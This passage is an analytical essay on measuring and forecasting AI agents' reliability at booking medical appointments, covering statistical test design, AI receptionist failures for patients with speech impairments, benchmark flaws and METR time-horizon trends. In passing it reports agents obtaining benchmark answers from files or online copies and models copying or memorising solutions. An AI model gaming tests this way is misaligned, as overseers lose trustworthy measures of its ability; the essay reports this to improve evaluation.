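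So the claim holds fairly well for a task that earns $5 when it succeeds and loses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of dollars when it fails unnoticed. A routine booking is near the bottom of that range. A patient would need far less than 99.999% reliability, unless rare disasters are much more common or expensive than in the example above.

There is a good case for a much lower threshold when failures do little harm and are easy to reverse, as many are. If the clinic texts a confirmation, which she would read anyway, she will probably spot a wrong date the same day. The failure then costs her $5 rather than $200, and delegation is worthwhile once the agent is at least 50% reliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants, whose output a person reviews, came into wide use despite imperfect reliability. They also imagine two file-management agents, each 80% accurate.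 One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents. A threshold of 99.9% would rule out both, although the first could be well worth using.

How far this applies to bookings depends on how many failures people notice in time, which seems to be unknown. A patient can spot a wrong date in a text message, but may not notice that a text never came. *AI in NHS care* (2026), a review of patient feedback by the national patient watchdog Healthwatch England, quotes someone who struggled through a surgery's AI system: "Booked and went today. Not a trace of my appt." Patients can't always undo a mistake they notice, because cancelling the wrong slot doesn't bring back the one they wanted, and the next free one may be three weeks away.

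If agents reliably reported their own failures, that would largely settle the matter in favour of lower thresholds, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. In simulated customer service, which is fairly close to booking, newer models were generally better at telling their successes from their failures. On a set of general tasks such as web research, newer models were not noticeably better, and some of the most recent were worse.

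### When the average hides a group

All these thresholds apply to an average over patients. If every request in the 500-patient test was possible, an agent with exactly 475 successes would pass despite failing 25 people. Those 25 could be scattered at random, or they could be every patient in the sample with a speech impairment.

Reports from England in 2026 show how this can happen. Emma, an AI receptionist made by QuantumLoopAI, answers the phone for family doctors' surgeries. According to NDTV's *Meet EMMA*, it takes calls for nearly one million patients. Emma works for the surgery, unlike the patient's agent in the forecast. It asks callers why they are ringing and sends a written request to staff, who decide what to do.

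Judith Butterfield, a 71-year-old recovering from a stroke, told the BBC that the AI receptionist Emma repeatedly failed to understand her when she tried to book an appointment, Digital Trends reports. The stroke had left her speech fragmented and weakened her right side. Emma asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the phone with only one hand. She eventually registered with another surgery, and her old one has since withdrawn the system. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* quotes a finding by the local watchdog, Healthwatch Rotherham, that Emma "does not respond well to variations in speech", including regional accents and speech impediments.

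The Next Web also reports a reply from Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, which says that Emma's training covered many accents and dialects, that callers can switch to a human at any time, and that over 90% of patients find the service better than before. That figure and Butterfield's account can both be true. If Emma could not understand 1% of a million patients, it would fail 10,000 people, but the average success rate would fall by only one percentage point. The 90% figure also doesn't measure whether patients got an appointment.

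The surgeries' own figures may miss these failures even when patients notice them. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) describes a patient in serious pain who needed to be seen that day. The system couldn't understand her, kept repeating itself, and told her to go to the emergency department. She hung up in tears, and the surgery counted the call as answered. Patients who changed surgery also dropped out of the complaints figures. Staff read every request that Emma passes on, but when a caller gives up there may be no request to read.

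These reports don't give a failure rate. Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. It also heard from patients, especially younger ones, who much preferred Emma to queuing on the phone. A surgery in Barnsley has used such a system longer than any other that the watchdog found. Staff morale collapsed at first, but the manager would still choose to use the system again. Other products have drawn complaints too. A patient with learning difficulties and speech problems told Healthwatch England that an AI system couldn't understand a request for a prescription.

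Even when staff catch a failure, fixing it takes work. Cellan-Jones visited a London surgery that had decided to drop Emma. A patient might say "I need medication", and Emma would pass that on without asking which one, so staff had to contact the patient to find out. If a surgery counts only the harm to patients, it will set its reliability threshold too low.

One remedy is to require the agent to reach the threshold in every group named in advance, as well as overall. But costs and benefits differ between groups, so the right threshold does too, sometimes in an unexpected direction. A patient who finds telephoning very hard gains more when an agent does it for her. If a success gains her $30 rather than $5, delegating without checking is worthwhile once the agent succeeds 87% of the time, compared with 97.6% for other patients. She might sensibly choose a personal agent that takes typed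 requests even if it makes more mistakes than others would accept.

That argument works only if she can choose. Butterfield's surgery chose Emma, and Butterfield bore the consequences. NHS England advises surgeries to keep other routes open for people who struggle with automated systems. Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers that always go straight to a person. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that this list was among the most valuable things they had, but almost no patients know about it, and at some surgeries they can join only by email or an online form. Where such a list works, the surgery can accept a lower success rate for those callers, because the AI no longer handles their calls. A forecaster would then have to exclude those callers from the task population and say so.

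Human performance is an even worse standard for a particular group of callers than for the average caller, because people also treat groups unequally. In accounts collected by Stamma, a British charity for people who stammer, one patient said human receptionists often told them the line was breaking up. In the study of Medicaid callers described earlier, callers speaking English got appointments far more often than those speaking Spanish. An agent that only had to match people within each group could reproduce that gap and still pass. A fixed minimum for every group avoids this.

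For the booking question, the groups might be patients who don't speak English comfortably, patients with a speech or hearing impairment, and patients with public insurance. Patients using the standard form don't have to speak to the agent, but a clinic may still insist on hearing from them directly. A random sample of 500 adults may include only a few people from a small group, so the team would have to recruit more of them and report their results separately to keep the extra patients from distorting the overall rate.

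## Testing whether an agent meets the threshold

An agent that is 94% reliable could reach the pass mark of 475 successes in 500 attempts by luck, and one that is 96% reliable could fall short. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each, provided that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts don't tend to fail together. Drawing requests at random meets the first condition, even though some requests are harder than others, because the chance of success is the same before anyone knows which request was drawn. The second condition is harder to guarantee.

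### How many attempts a claim needs

The simplest test allows no failures. If an agent's reliability is *p*, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is *p*ⁿ. Suppose a tester wants to show that reliability is at least 95%, and will accept a 5% risk of passing an agent that only just misses that standard. The tester solves

0.95ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

and rounds up to 59 attempts. Statisticians say that 59 straight successes show 95% reliability at 95% confidence, where the confidence is how often the test would stop an agent just below the threshold.

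A tester who allows one failure has to add the chance of exactly one failure, *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none. The test then needs more attempts:

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Attempts if no failure is allowed | Attempts if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The middle column is close to 3 divided by the failure rate, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln *p* is close to −(1 − *p*) when *p* is near 1. This is the rule of three, which also implies that after *n* attempts without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. For the patient with fifty trouble-free bookings, the failure rate is probably below about 6%.

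Although these tests rarely pass an agent that is less than 99% reliable, they often fail one that is more reliable than that. An agent that is 99.5% reliable has only a 22% chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of getting through 299 attempts without a failure. Allowing one failure in 473 attempts raises that to 32%. To pass the agent about 80% of the time, the tester would need roughly 1,950 attempts and would have to allow up to 12 failures. Each attempt costs the tester money and takes up a receptionist's time, so a forecast that requires 99.9% reliability may never get a proper test.

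An agent passes the 500-patient test if its observed success rate reaches 95%, with no requirement for 95% confidence. To show 95% reliability at 95% confidence, it would need 484 successes. The table compares the two pass marks, assuming that every request was possible and that attempts are independent.

| True reliability | Chance of at least 475 successes | Chance of at least 484 successes |
|---|---|---|
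| 93% | 4% | under 1% |
| 94% | 20% | under 1% |
| 95% | 55% | 3% |
| 96% | 89% | 22% |
| 97% | 99% | 67% |

The forecast is about whether an agent will pass, so the forecaster has to allow for luck. The team may also test several agents. If it tests five, each truly 94% reliable, the chance that at least one reaches 475 is about 67%. A pass mark of 484 would nearly remove that problem, but it would fail most agents that are truly 96% reliable. The better mark depends on whether trusting a bad agent is worse than waiting for a good one. A forecaster who keeps 475 should at least treat a pass as weaker evidence if the team tested many agents.

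An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of success rates consistent with a test result. For 475 successes in 500 attempts, it runs from 92.7% to 96.7%. An agent with a true success rate of 92.7% would get 475 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96.7% would get 475 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A common shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable near 100%. After 59 successes in 59 attempts, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly rules out any chance of failure, whereas the exact interval starts at 93.9%.

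### Stopping early

Stopping a test as soon as the results look convincing, as testers often want to, invalidates the calculation unless they planned for it. An agent that succeeds exactly 95% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on all 59 attempts if that number is fixed in advance. If testing continues until the agent succeeds 59 times in a row, that will take about 390 attempts on average. A developer who published only that run would appear to have proved that the agent is more than 95% reliable.

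Sequential tests let the tester stop early under rules set in advance. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester picks one reliability that is too low, say 95%, and one that is clearly good enough, say 98%. After each attempt, the tester updates the ratio of how likely the results so far would be at 98% to how likely they would be at 95%. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The agent passes if the ratio reaches 18 and fails if it falls to about 0.105. These limits keep the risk of passing a 95% agent near 5% and the risk of failing a 98% agent near 10%.

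With these settings, an agent passes after 93 straight successes, and each failure adds 29 or 30 to the number of successes required. An agent that fails three of its first ten attempts fails the test. The test takes about 200 attempts on average for an agent that succeeds 98% of the time and 120 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same risks of error needs about 310.

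The saving is smaller for appointments, because each attempt can take five business days and the team would have to run many at once. The team could check the ratio after each batch of 50 patients. It would also need to set a maximum number of attempts, because the forecast has a deadline and the ratio can stay between the two limits for a long time if the agent's success rate is between 95% and 98%.

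### Calls that fail together

If a clinic's website blocks automated visitors, the agent may fail for the same reason with every patient who wants that clinic. Ten calls to one clinic therefore provide less information than one call to each of ten clinics. The difference depends on the correlation between results within a clinic, which is 0 if one call's result doesn't help predict the next and 1 if all calls to the same clinic end the same way.

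The tester divides the number of calls by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of calls to each clinic and *ρ* is the correlation. For 30 clinics, 10 calls each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 300 calls are worth about 81 independent ones. If all 300 succeeded, a tester who ignored the clinics would claim 99% reliability, but 81 independent successes support a claim of only about 96.4%.

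If the correlation between calls to the same clinic is 0.3, calling 30 clinics repeatedly can never give more information than 30/0.3 = 100 independent calls. One call to each of 300 clinics would be far better. The 500-patient test already spreads its calls widely, but seemingly separate clinics may use the same portal software, and one update by the supplier could stop an agent at all of them. The team should therefore add anonymous codes for the clinic and the software supplier to its published table, so that others can estimate the correlation.

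The 0.3 figure is only an illustration, but real failure records show this problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Waymo's rate appears to fall by about 2% a month if the events are treated as independent, but the statistical support is weak, and the fall is indistinguishable from no change once the extra variation is allowed for. Cruise's counts showed hardly any extra variation, so a tester has to estimate the effect for each system rather than assume a standard correction.

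### Running the same request again

Researchers often run each test case several times because repeating a case takes less effort than writing a new one. Repeated runs show how consistently an agent performs on those cases, but provide little evidence about other cases. Researchers summarise the results with two statistics, pass@k and pass^k. If an agent succeeds on a case with probability *p*, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, *p*ᵏ. Each statistic is then averaged over all cases. In the experiment with 507 business errands described at the start, Qwen3.8-27B's pass@20 was 89.35% and its pass^20 was 10.93%.

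Pass^k can be estimated as the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a case, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

Agents with the same reliability can have very different values of pass^k:

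| Agent, each 90% reliable on average | pass^8 | Chance that eight new requests all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every case | 43% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the cases, 80% of the time on the rest | 58% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on nine cases in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 43% |

The last column gives the chance that the next eight patients all get appointments. Pass^8 is often mistaken for this chance. But each patient brings a new request, so the chance depends only on the agent's average success rate. It is 0.9⁸, or 43%, for all three agents, even when pass^8 is 58%. So pass^k can't replace reliability in the forecast.

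It is still useful for deciding what to do about failures. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides the rate at which all repeats succeed by the average success rate. With eight repeats, the three agents in the table would score 48%, 65% and 100%. If the last agent's impossible cases are easy to recognise, a clinic could send them straight to a person. That wouldn't work for the first agent, because it may fail on any case.

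### From τ-bench to phone calls

The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents by Yao and colleagues. The test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent chats with the customer and edits the company's records under a written policy. The grader then compares the final records with the correct ones.

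A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added support tasks for phone and internet service, where customers must do some steps themselves. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that success rates fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a customer instead of doing everything alone. A booking agent that needs the patient to pass on a login code may have similar trouble. In March 2026 the maintainers released τ³-bench, with corrected tasks, a banking section and spoken calls.

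Speech was much harder than text. In *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31–51% in clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, attributes the gap mainly to identity checks, because once an agent mishears a name or an email address, the later steps fail too.

More recent voice systems do better, but remain far below 95%. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) tested five voice set-ups on 4,500 simulated calls in six languages. xAI's Grok completed 75.1% on average, and the best OpenAI set-up 55.7%. Completion rates in Korean and Mandarin were well below those in English, mainly because agents failed to find the customer's record. In repeated tests of the OpenAI and Google systems, exact lookups succeeded in 81–85% of English calls but only 26–56% of Korean ones. Korean speakers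 say the family name first, and many agents entered it as the given name. An agent booking for a Korean-speaking patient would probably work from a typed form, which avoids that mistake, but it would still have to spell the name to a receptionist.

When comparing languages, Ray and colleagues also sensibly averaged the attempts at each task and treated the 150 tasks, not the individual calls, as the independent units. But because they made only one or two attempts per task, their study measures average completion much better than consistency. Other benchmarks do reward consistency. For instance, one CAR-bench contest track ranks teams partly by pass^3.

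### Princeton's twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton define reliability more broadly, with repeated success as one part of it. In the version of their study for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. These were GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of the data and made a fifth of tool calls fail. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

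| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability (3) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
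| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the breaches do |

An overall score averages the first three groups, leaving out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. In the results published on Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, the overall score from 0.69 to 0.87, and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. An outcome consistency of 1 means that an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 means that it succeeds half the time. Agents coped well with failing tools, but rewording a request could still make them perform worse. They also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which may not matter to a patient but makes failures harder to trace.

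The tracker describes several changes since the first version of the study. The researchers added four new models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Readers found a mistake in the outcome consistency formula, which gave a task zero unless all five attempts agreed, so four successes in five scored the same as three. The corrected formula, (2*p* − 1)², gives a task with four successes 0.36. The researchers also blocked three ways for agents to get GAIA's answers, including reading a file that contained them and finding copies online.

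Their central finding, that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, depends partly on how they built the overall score. Robustness makes up a third of that score and is already between 0.84 and 0.99, so it has little room to rise, while accuracy had much more. This makes comparing the two slopes a little unfair to newer models. Agents that fail consistently also score well on outcome consistency. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on it, higher than several agents that succeed far more often.

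The overall score isn't fully separate from accuracy either. Its predictability part is a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, which the study reverses so that higher is better. Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence after every task. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its predictability rises from 0.35 to 0.83, even though it is no better at telling which tasks it will fail. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, strongly recommends the study but objects that the overall score depends on the choice of weights.

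Rabanser and colleagues answer a more basic objection, that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out, rightly it seems, that current agents are far from perfect and that two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The limits they list include using only one set of supporting software per benchmark and relying on a language model to judge safety. They also turned off random variation in the models' output where they could, so the scores may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use.

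For the appointment forecast, the separate metrics are more useful than the overall score. An overall score of 0.87 is not a success rate, so a tester cannot compare it with a threshold of 95%. But if the agent does poorly on reworded requests, its success on a standard form may not carry over to patients who describe their needs in their own words.

### How sure the agent is

The Princeton researchers had agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, and used the ratings to measure calibration and discrimination separately. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every booking and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the patient can't use its ratings to decide which bookings to check. Discrimination is scored as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

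Recent models are better calibrated, but discrimination on the tracker runs only from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. A patient who used that agent's confidence to decide which bookings to check would do hardly better than by choosing at random. The PREreview reviewer also objects to relying on agents' self-reports. Rabanser and colleagues reply that self-reports are the only practical option for most users of commercial models, who can't see the models' internal workings. Other methods might reveal more, but most patients won't have access to them.

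An agent's calibration is separate from a forecaster's. When an agent says it is 95% sure it made a booking correctly, the claim is about one completed attempt, and somebody can check it with the clinic the same day. A forecaster who gives a 40% probability is predicting whether an agent will pass the whole test by a deadline years away. An agent could therefore report its own failures perfectly while forecasters remained badly overconfident about the date. An average stated confidence of 95% is also not evidence that an agent is 95% reliable, since the agent may be overconfident.

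### When the test is wrong

At high thresholds, even a small grading error can decide the result. If a grader wrongly fails one correct attempt in a hundred, a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of getting 299 passes in a row. If a grader instead overlooks a fifth of real failures, an agent that succeeds 98.75% of the time will appear to succeed 99% of the time.

Faulty test tasks are common, even in widely used benchmarks. An earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton study used only the other 26. On the corrected set, accuracy rose for every agent, and most looked better calibrated because the grader no longer marked confident correct answers as wrong. Princeton HAL withdrew one agent's *TAU-bench Airline* results in December 2025 because the agent had been given worked examples that included questions from the test.

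The best-documented cases of flawed tests come from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, each with automatic tests that decide whether a fix works. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

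That is about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If no agent could solve them honestly, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the test may explain most of the gap between that score and 100%. The 59.4% rate applies only to problems that were already causing trouble, so extending it to the rest would be a mistake.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions from memory. Bad tests could therefore make scores too low and memorised answers could make them too high, with no easy way to tell which effect was larger.

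OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then also audited SWE-Bench Pro, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a human researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks, some of which had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

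Others had noticed problems with the same benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer's audit of the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

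A test with real patients avoids some of these problems, because an agent can't memorise the answer to a request that hasn't been made yet. But somebody still has to decide whether an appointment "matches the form", and reviewers will sometimes disagree, as OpenAI's did. Two people should grade each attempt separately and publish how often they agreed.

Rechecking successes as well as failures can decide a close result. Suppose an agent succeeds in 470 of 500 attempts, and its developer shows that 6 of the 30 failures were the tester's fault. Removing those 6 would raise the success rate from 94% to 95.1%. An equally careful check of the 470 successes might find several that should have been marked as failures, but the developer has no reason to look for them. In simulated tests, the simulated customer can also cause errors. When native speakers examined 104 failed calls in *τ-Multilingual*,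 they blamed the simulated caller for 5. In *τ-Voice*, the agent was at fault in 79–90% of failures, leaving 10–21% with other causes.

### After the test

A test result applies to the version of the agent that was tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its workflow change, because the old evidence may no longer apply. Companies update their models often, sometimes during the weeks that a 500-patient test would take. The team should record the exact version and ask the developer not to change it until the last attempt ends. Otherwise the final count may combine attempts by two versions, neither of which made all 500.

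The clinics will keep changing too, and the developer can't prevent that. This doesn't matter for the forecast once an agent has passed, because the forecast is only about whether one passes before the deadline, but a patient choosing an agent six months later needs newer evidence.

Small follow-up checks can easily miss a drop in an agent's reliability. Suppose a team tests a booking agent on 50 new requests every month and raises an alarm after six or more failures. An agent that is still 95% reliable would set off a false alarm about 4% of the time. If its reliability fell to 90%, it would fail twice as many bookings, but a single month's check would catch the drop only 38% of the time.

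## Predicting the date from trends in measured performance

The 500-patient test has no past results, so forecasters can't extrapolate from earlier scores to estimate when an agent will reach 475. Instead, they usually use a trend in some other measurement and make assumptions about how that measurement relates to booking an appointment. The most widely quoted trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of the software tasks that agents can complete, which has been doubling every few months.

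### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Harder ones include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and making a slow financial program run thirty times faster (eight hours). A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. If nobody finished a task, an expert estimates its length.

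Agents then attempt each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For every agent, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *S*(*t*) is the probability of success on a task that takes a skilled person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The steepness *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

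*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*b*)

With *b* = 0.8, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 50 minutes. Both horizons are measured by how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish a task several times faster.

Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. The points lie close to a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. The table shows some of the horizons from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used 228 tasks.

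| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The values for recent models are probably a little high. Alexander Barry, in a research note for METR (2026), explains that correcting a fitting mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding the few publicly available tasks would reduce that to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did so well on four machine-learning tasks.

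The doubling time depends on the starting year. It is 196 days since 2019 (95% interval 162 to 223, from an older set of tasks), 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024, for which METR gives no interval. The calculations below use four months, which is close to the figure since 2023.

These tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best agents. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and people have been timed on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published an update with much longer tasks.

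### A ten-minute task at 99%

METR reports 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's tracker for new results, explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

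The following calculation is therefore only illustrative. It assumes that booking an appointment takes a skilled person ten minutes, that METR's curve still holds at 99% success, and that the best agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the highest value METR considers reliable. It sets the curve's steepness to 0.8, about the value that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's data.

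At 99%, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, which raised to the power 1/0.8 is about 1/312. The agent's 99% horizon is therefore 16 hours divided by 312, or about three minutes. For the 99% horizon to reach ten minutes, *h* would have to be 312 times ten minutes, or about 52 hours. That is 1.7 doublings from 16 hours, which would take about seven months.

But METR's tasks are mostly programming. Kwa reports that when METR's researchers applied the same method to other fields, horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because agents perceive screens poorly. Visual computer use means operating software from images of the screen, and booking on a clinic's website is much more like that than like programming. Closing a 40- to 100-fold gap takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which adds 21 to 27 months to the forecast.

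| Reliability on a ten-minute task | 50% horizon needed | Months away for software tasks | Months away for visual computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.6 hours | already passed | 16 to 21 |
| 99% | 52 hours | 7 | 28 to 33 |
| 99.9% | 936 hours | 23 | 45 to 50 |

Counting from May 2026, the 95% row gives a date between September 2027 and early 2028, and the 99% row gives a date between September 2028 and February 2029. The finished question requires 95% by the end of 2028, so on these assumptions an agent would pass some months before the deadline. If the question required 99%, the deadline would fall within the predicted range.

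Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 17 months in this projection. Rabanser and colleagues expected successive nines to be about equally hard. METR's curve implies much the same, because each step multiplies the odds of success by about ten. Nobody has tested the curve at 99.9%, so this agreement isn't independent evidence.

Results on everyday web tasks provide a rough check on the visual estimate. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than 16 hours is about 10 to 24 minutes, for which the curve predicts success on 49% to 67% of ten-minute tasks. The best agents on the two sets of web tasks described at the start passed 33.3% and 54.55%. The comparison is loose because those tasks had strict pass marks and many probably take a person longer than ten minutes, but it doesn't suggest that the 40- to 100-fold penalty is far too severe.

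The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the estimate of *h*. If the estimate of *h* is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time, or four months. But for 99% reliability in visual computer use, the wait is 20 to 24 months if *h* doubles every 89 days and 45 to 54 months if it doubles every 196 days. The gap between fields is also uncertain, because it may have changed since the July 2025 comparison, and that comparison didn't include telephone calls.

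### The shape of the curve

The choice of curve makes a modest difference at 50% and a huge one at 99%. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life:

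*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If an agent's success rate decays exponentially with task length, an agent with a 16-hour half-life succeeds 99% of the time on 14-minute tasks. On this curve, agents already reach 99% on ten-minute software tasks. They would reach it on ten-minute visual computer-use tasks in 19 to 25 months, compared with 28 to 33 months on METR's curve.

The steepness of METR's own curve matters about as much:

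| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 99% horizon | Wait for a ten-minute software task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 14 minutes | already passed |
| METR's curve, *b* = 1.0 | 9.7 minutes | under a month |
| METR's curve, *b* = 0.8 | 3 minutes | 7 months |
| METR's curve, *b* = 0.6 | 27 seconds | 18 months |

All three values of *b* are plausible. Zhao's estimates include 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 and, on METR's older set of tasks, 1.11 for GPT-5. On the newer set, GPT-5's estimate is 0.79, so *b* depends on the tasks as well as the agent. Barry found that using one steepness for all agents predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate one for each agent, so forecasters should probably give little weight to the low estimate for Opus 4.6.

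A few failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the whole curve. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

Those occasional failures also cause a problem at high thresholds. One alternative METR tried assumes that every agent has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however short. With *h* and *b* unchanged, that cuts the 99% horizon in the example from three minutes to 1.3 minutes. There would be no 99.9% horizon, so a longer 50% horizon could never make the agent reliable enough for someone who needs 99.9%.

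### Do agents become less likely to fail as they go on?

The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. Ord first proposed that the hazard is constant. According to Zhao, Fergus Hamilton then fitted curves that allowed it to change, and found that it seemed to fall as a task went on, for both people and the best AI models. In February 2026 Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard and that it declines. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Hamilton's fits for the best models would put the 99% horizon between about 50 seconds and nine minutes.

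Zhao objects that the fitted curves can't show whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in every ten minutes of work on half of all tasks, and a 1% chance on the other half. Over the first ten minutes, 25.5% of all attempts fail. Most of these failures are on hard tasks, so easy tasks make up more of the remaining attempts, and the share of surviving attempts that fail drops to 17% in the next ten minutes and 11% in the ten after that.

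Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves a stronger result under a standard model of how tasks differ. Whenever *b* is below 1, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right, because each task has only one length.

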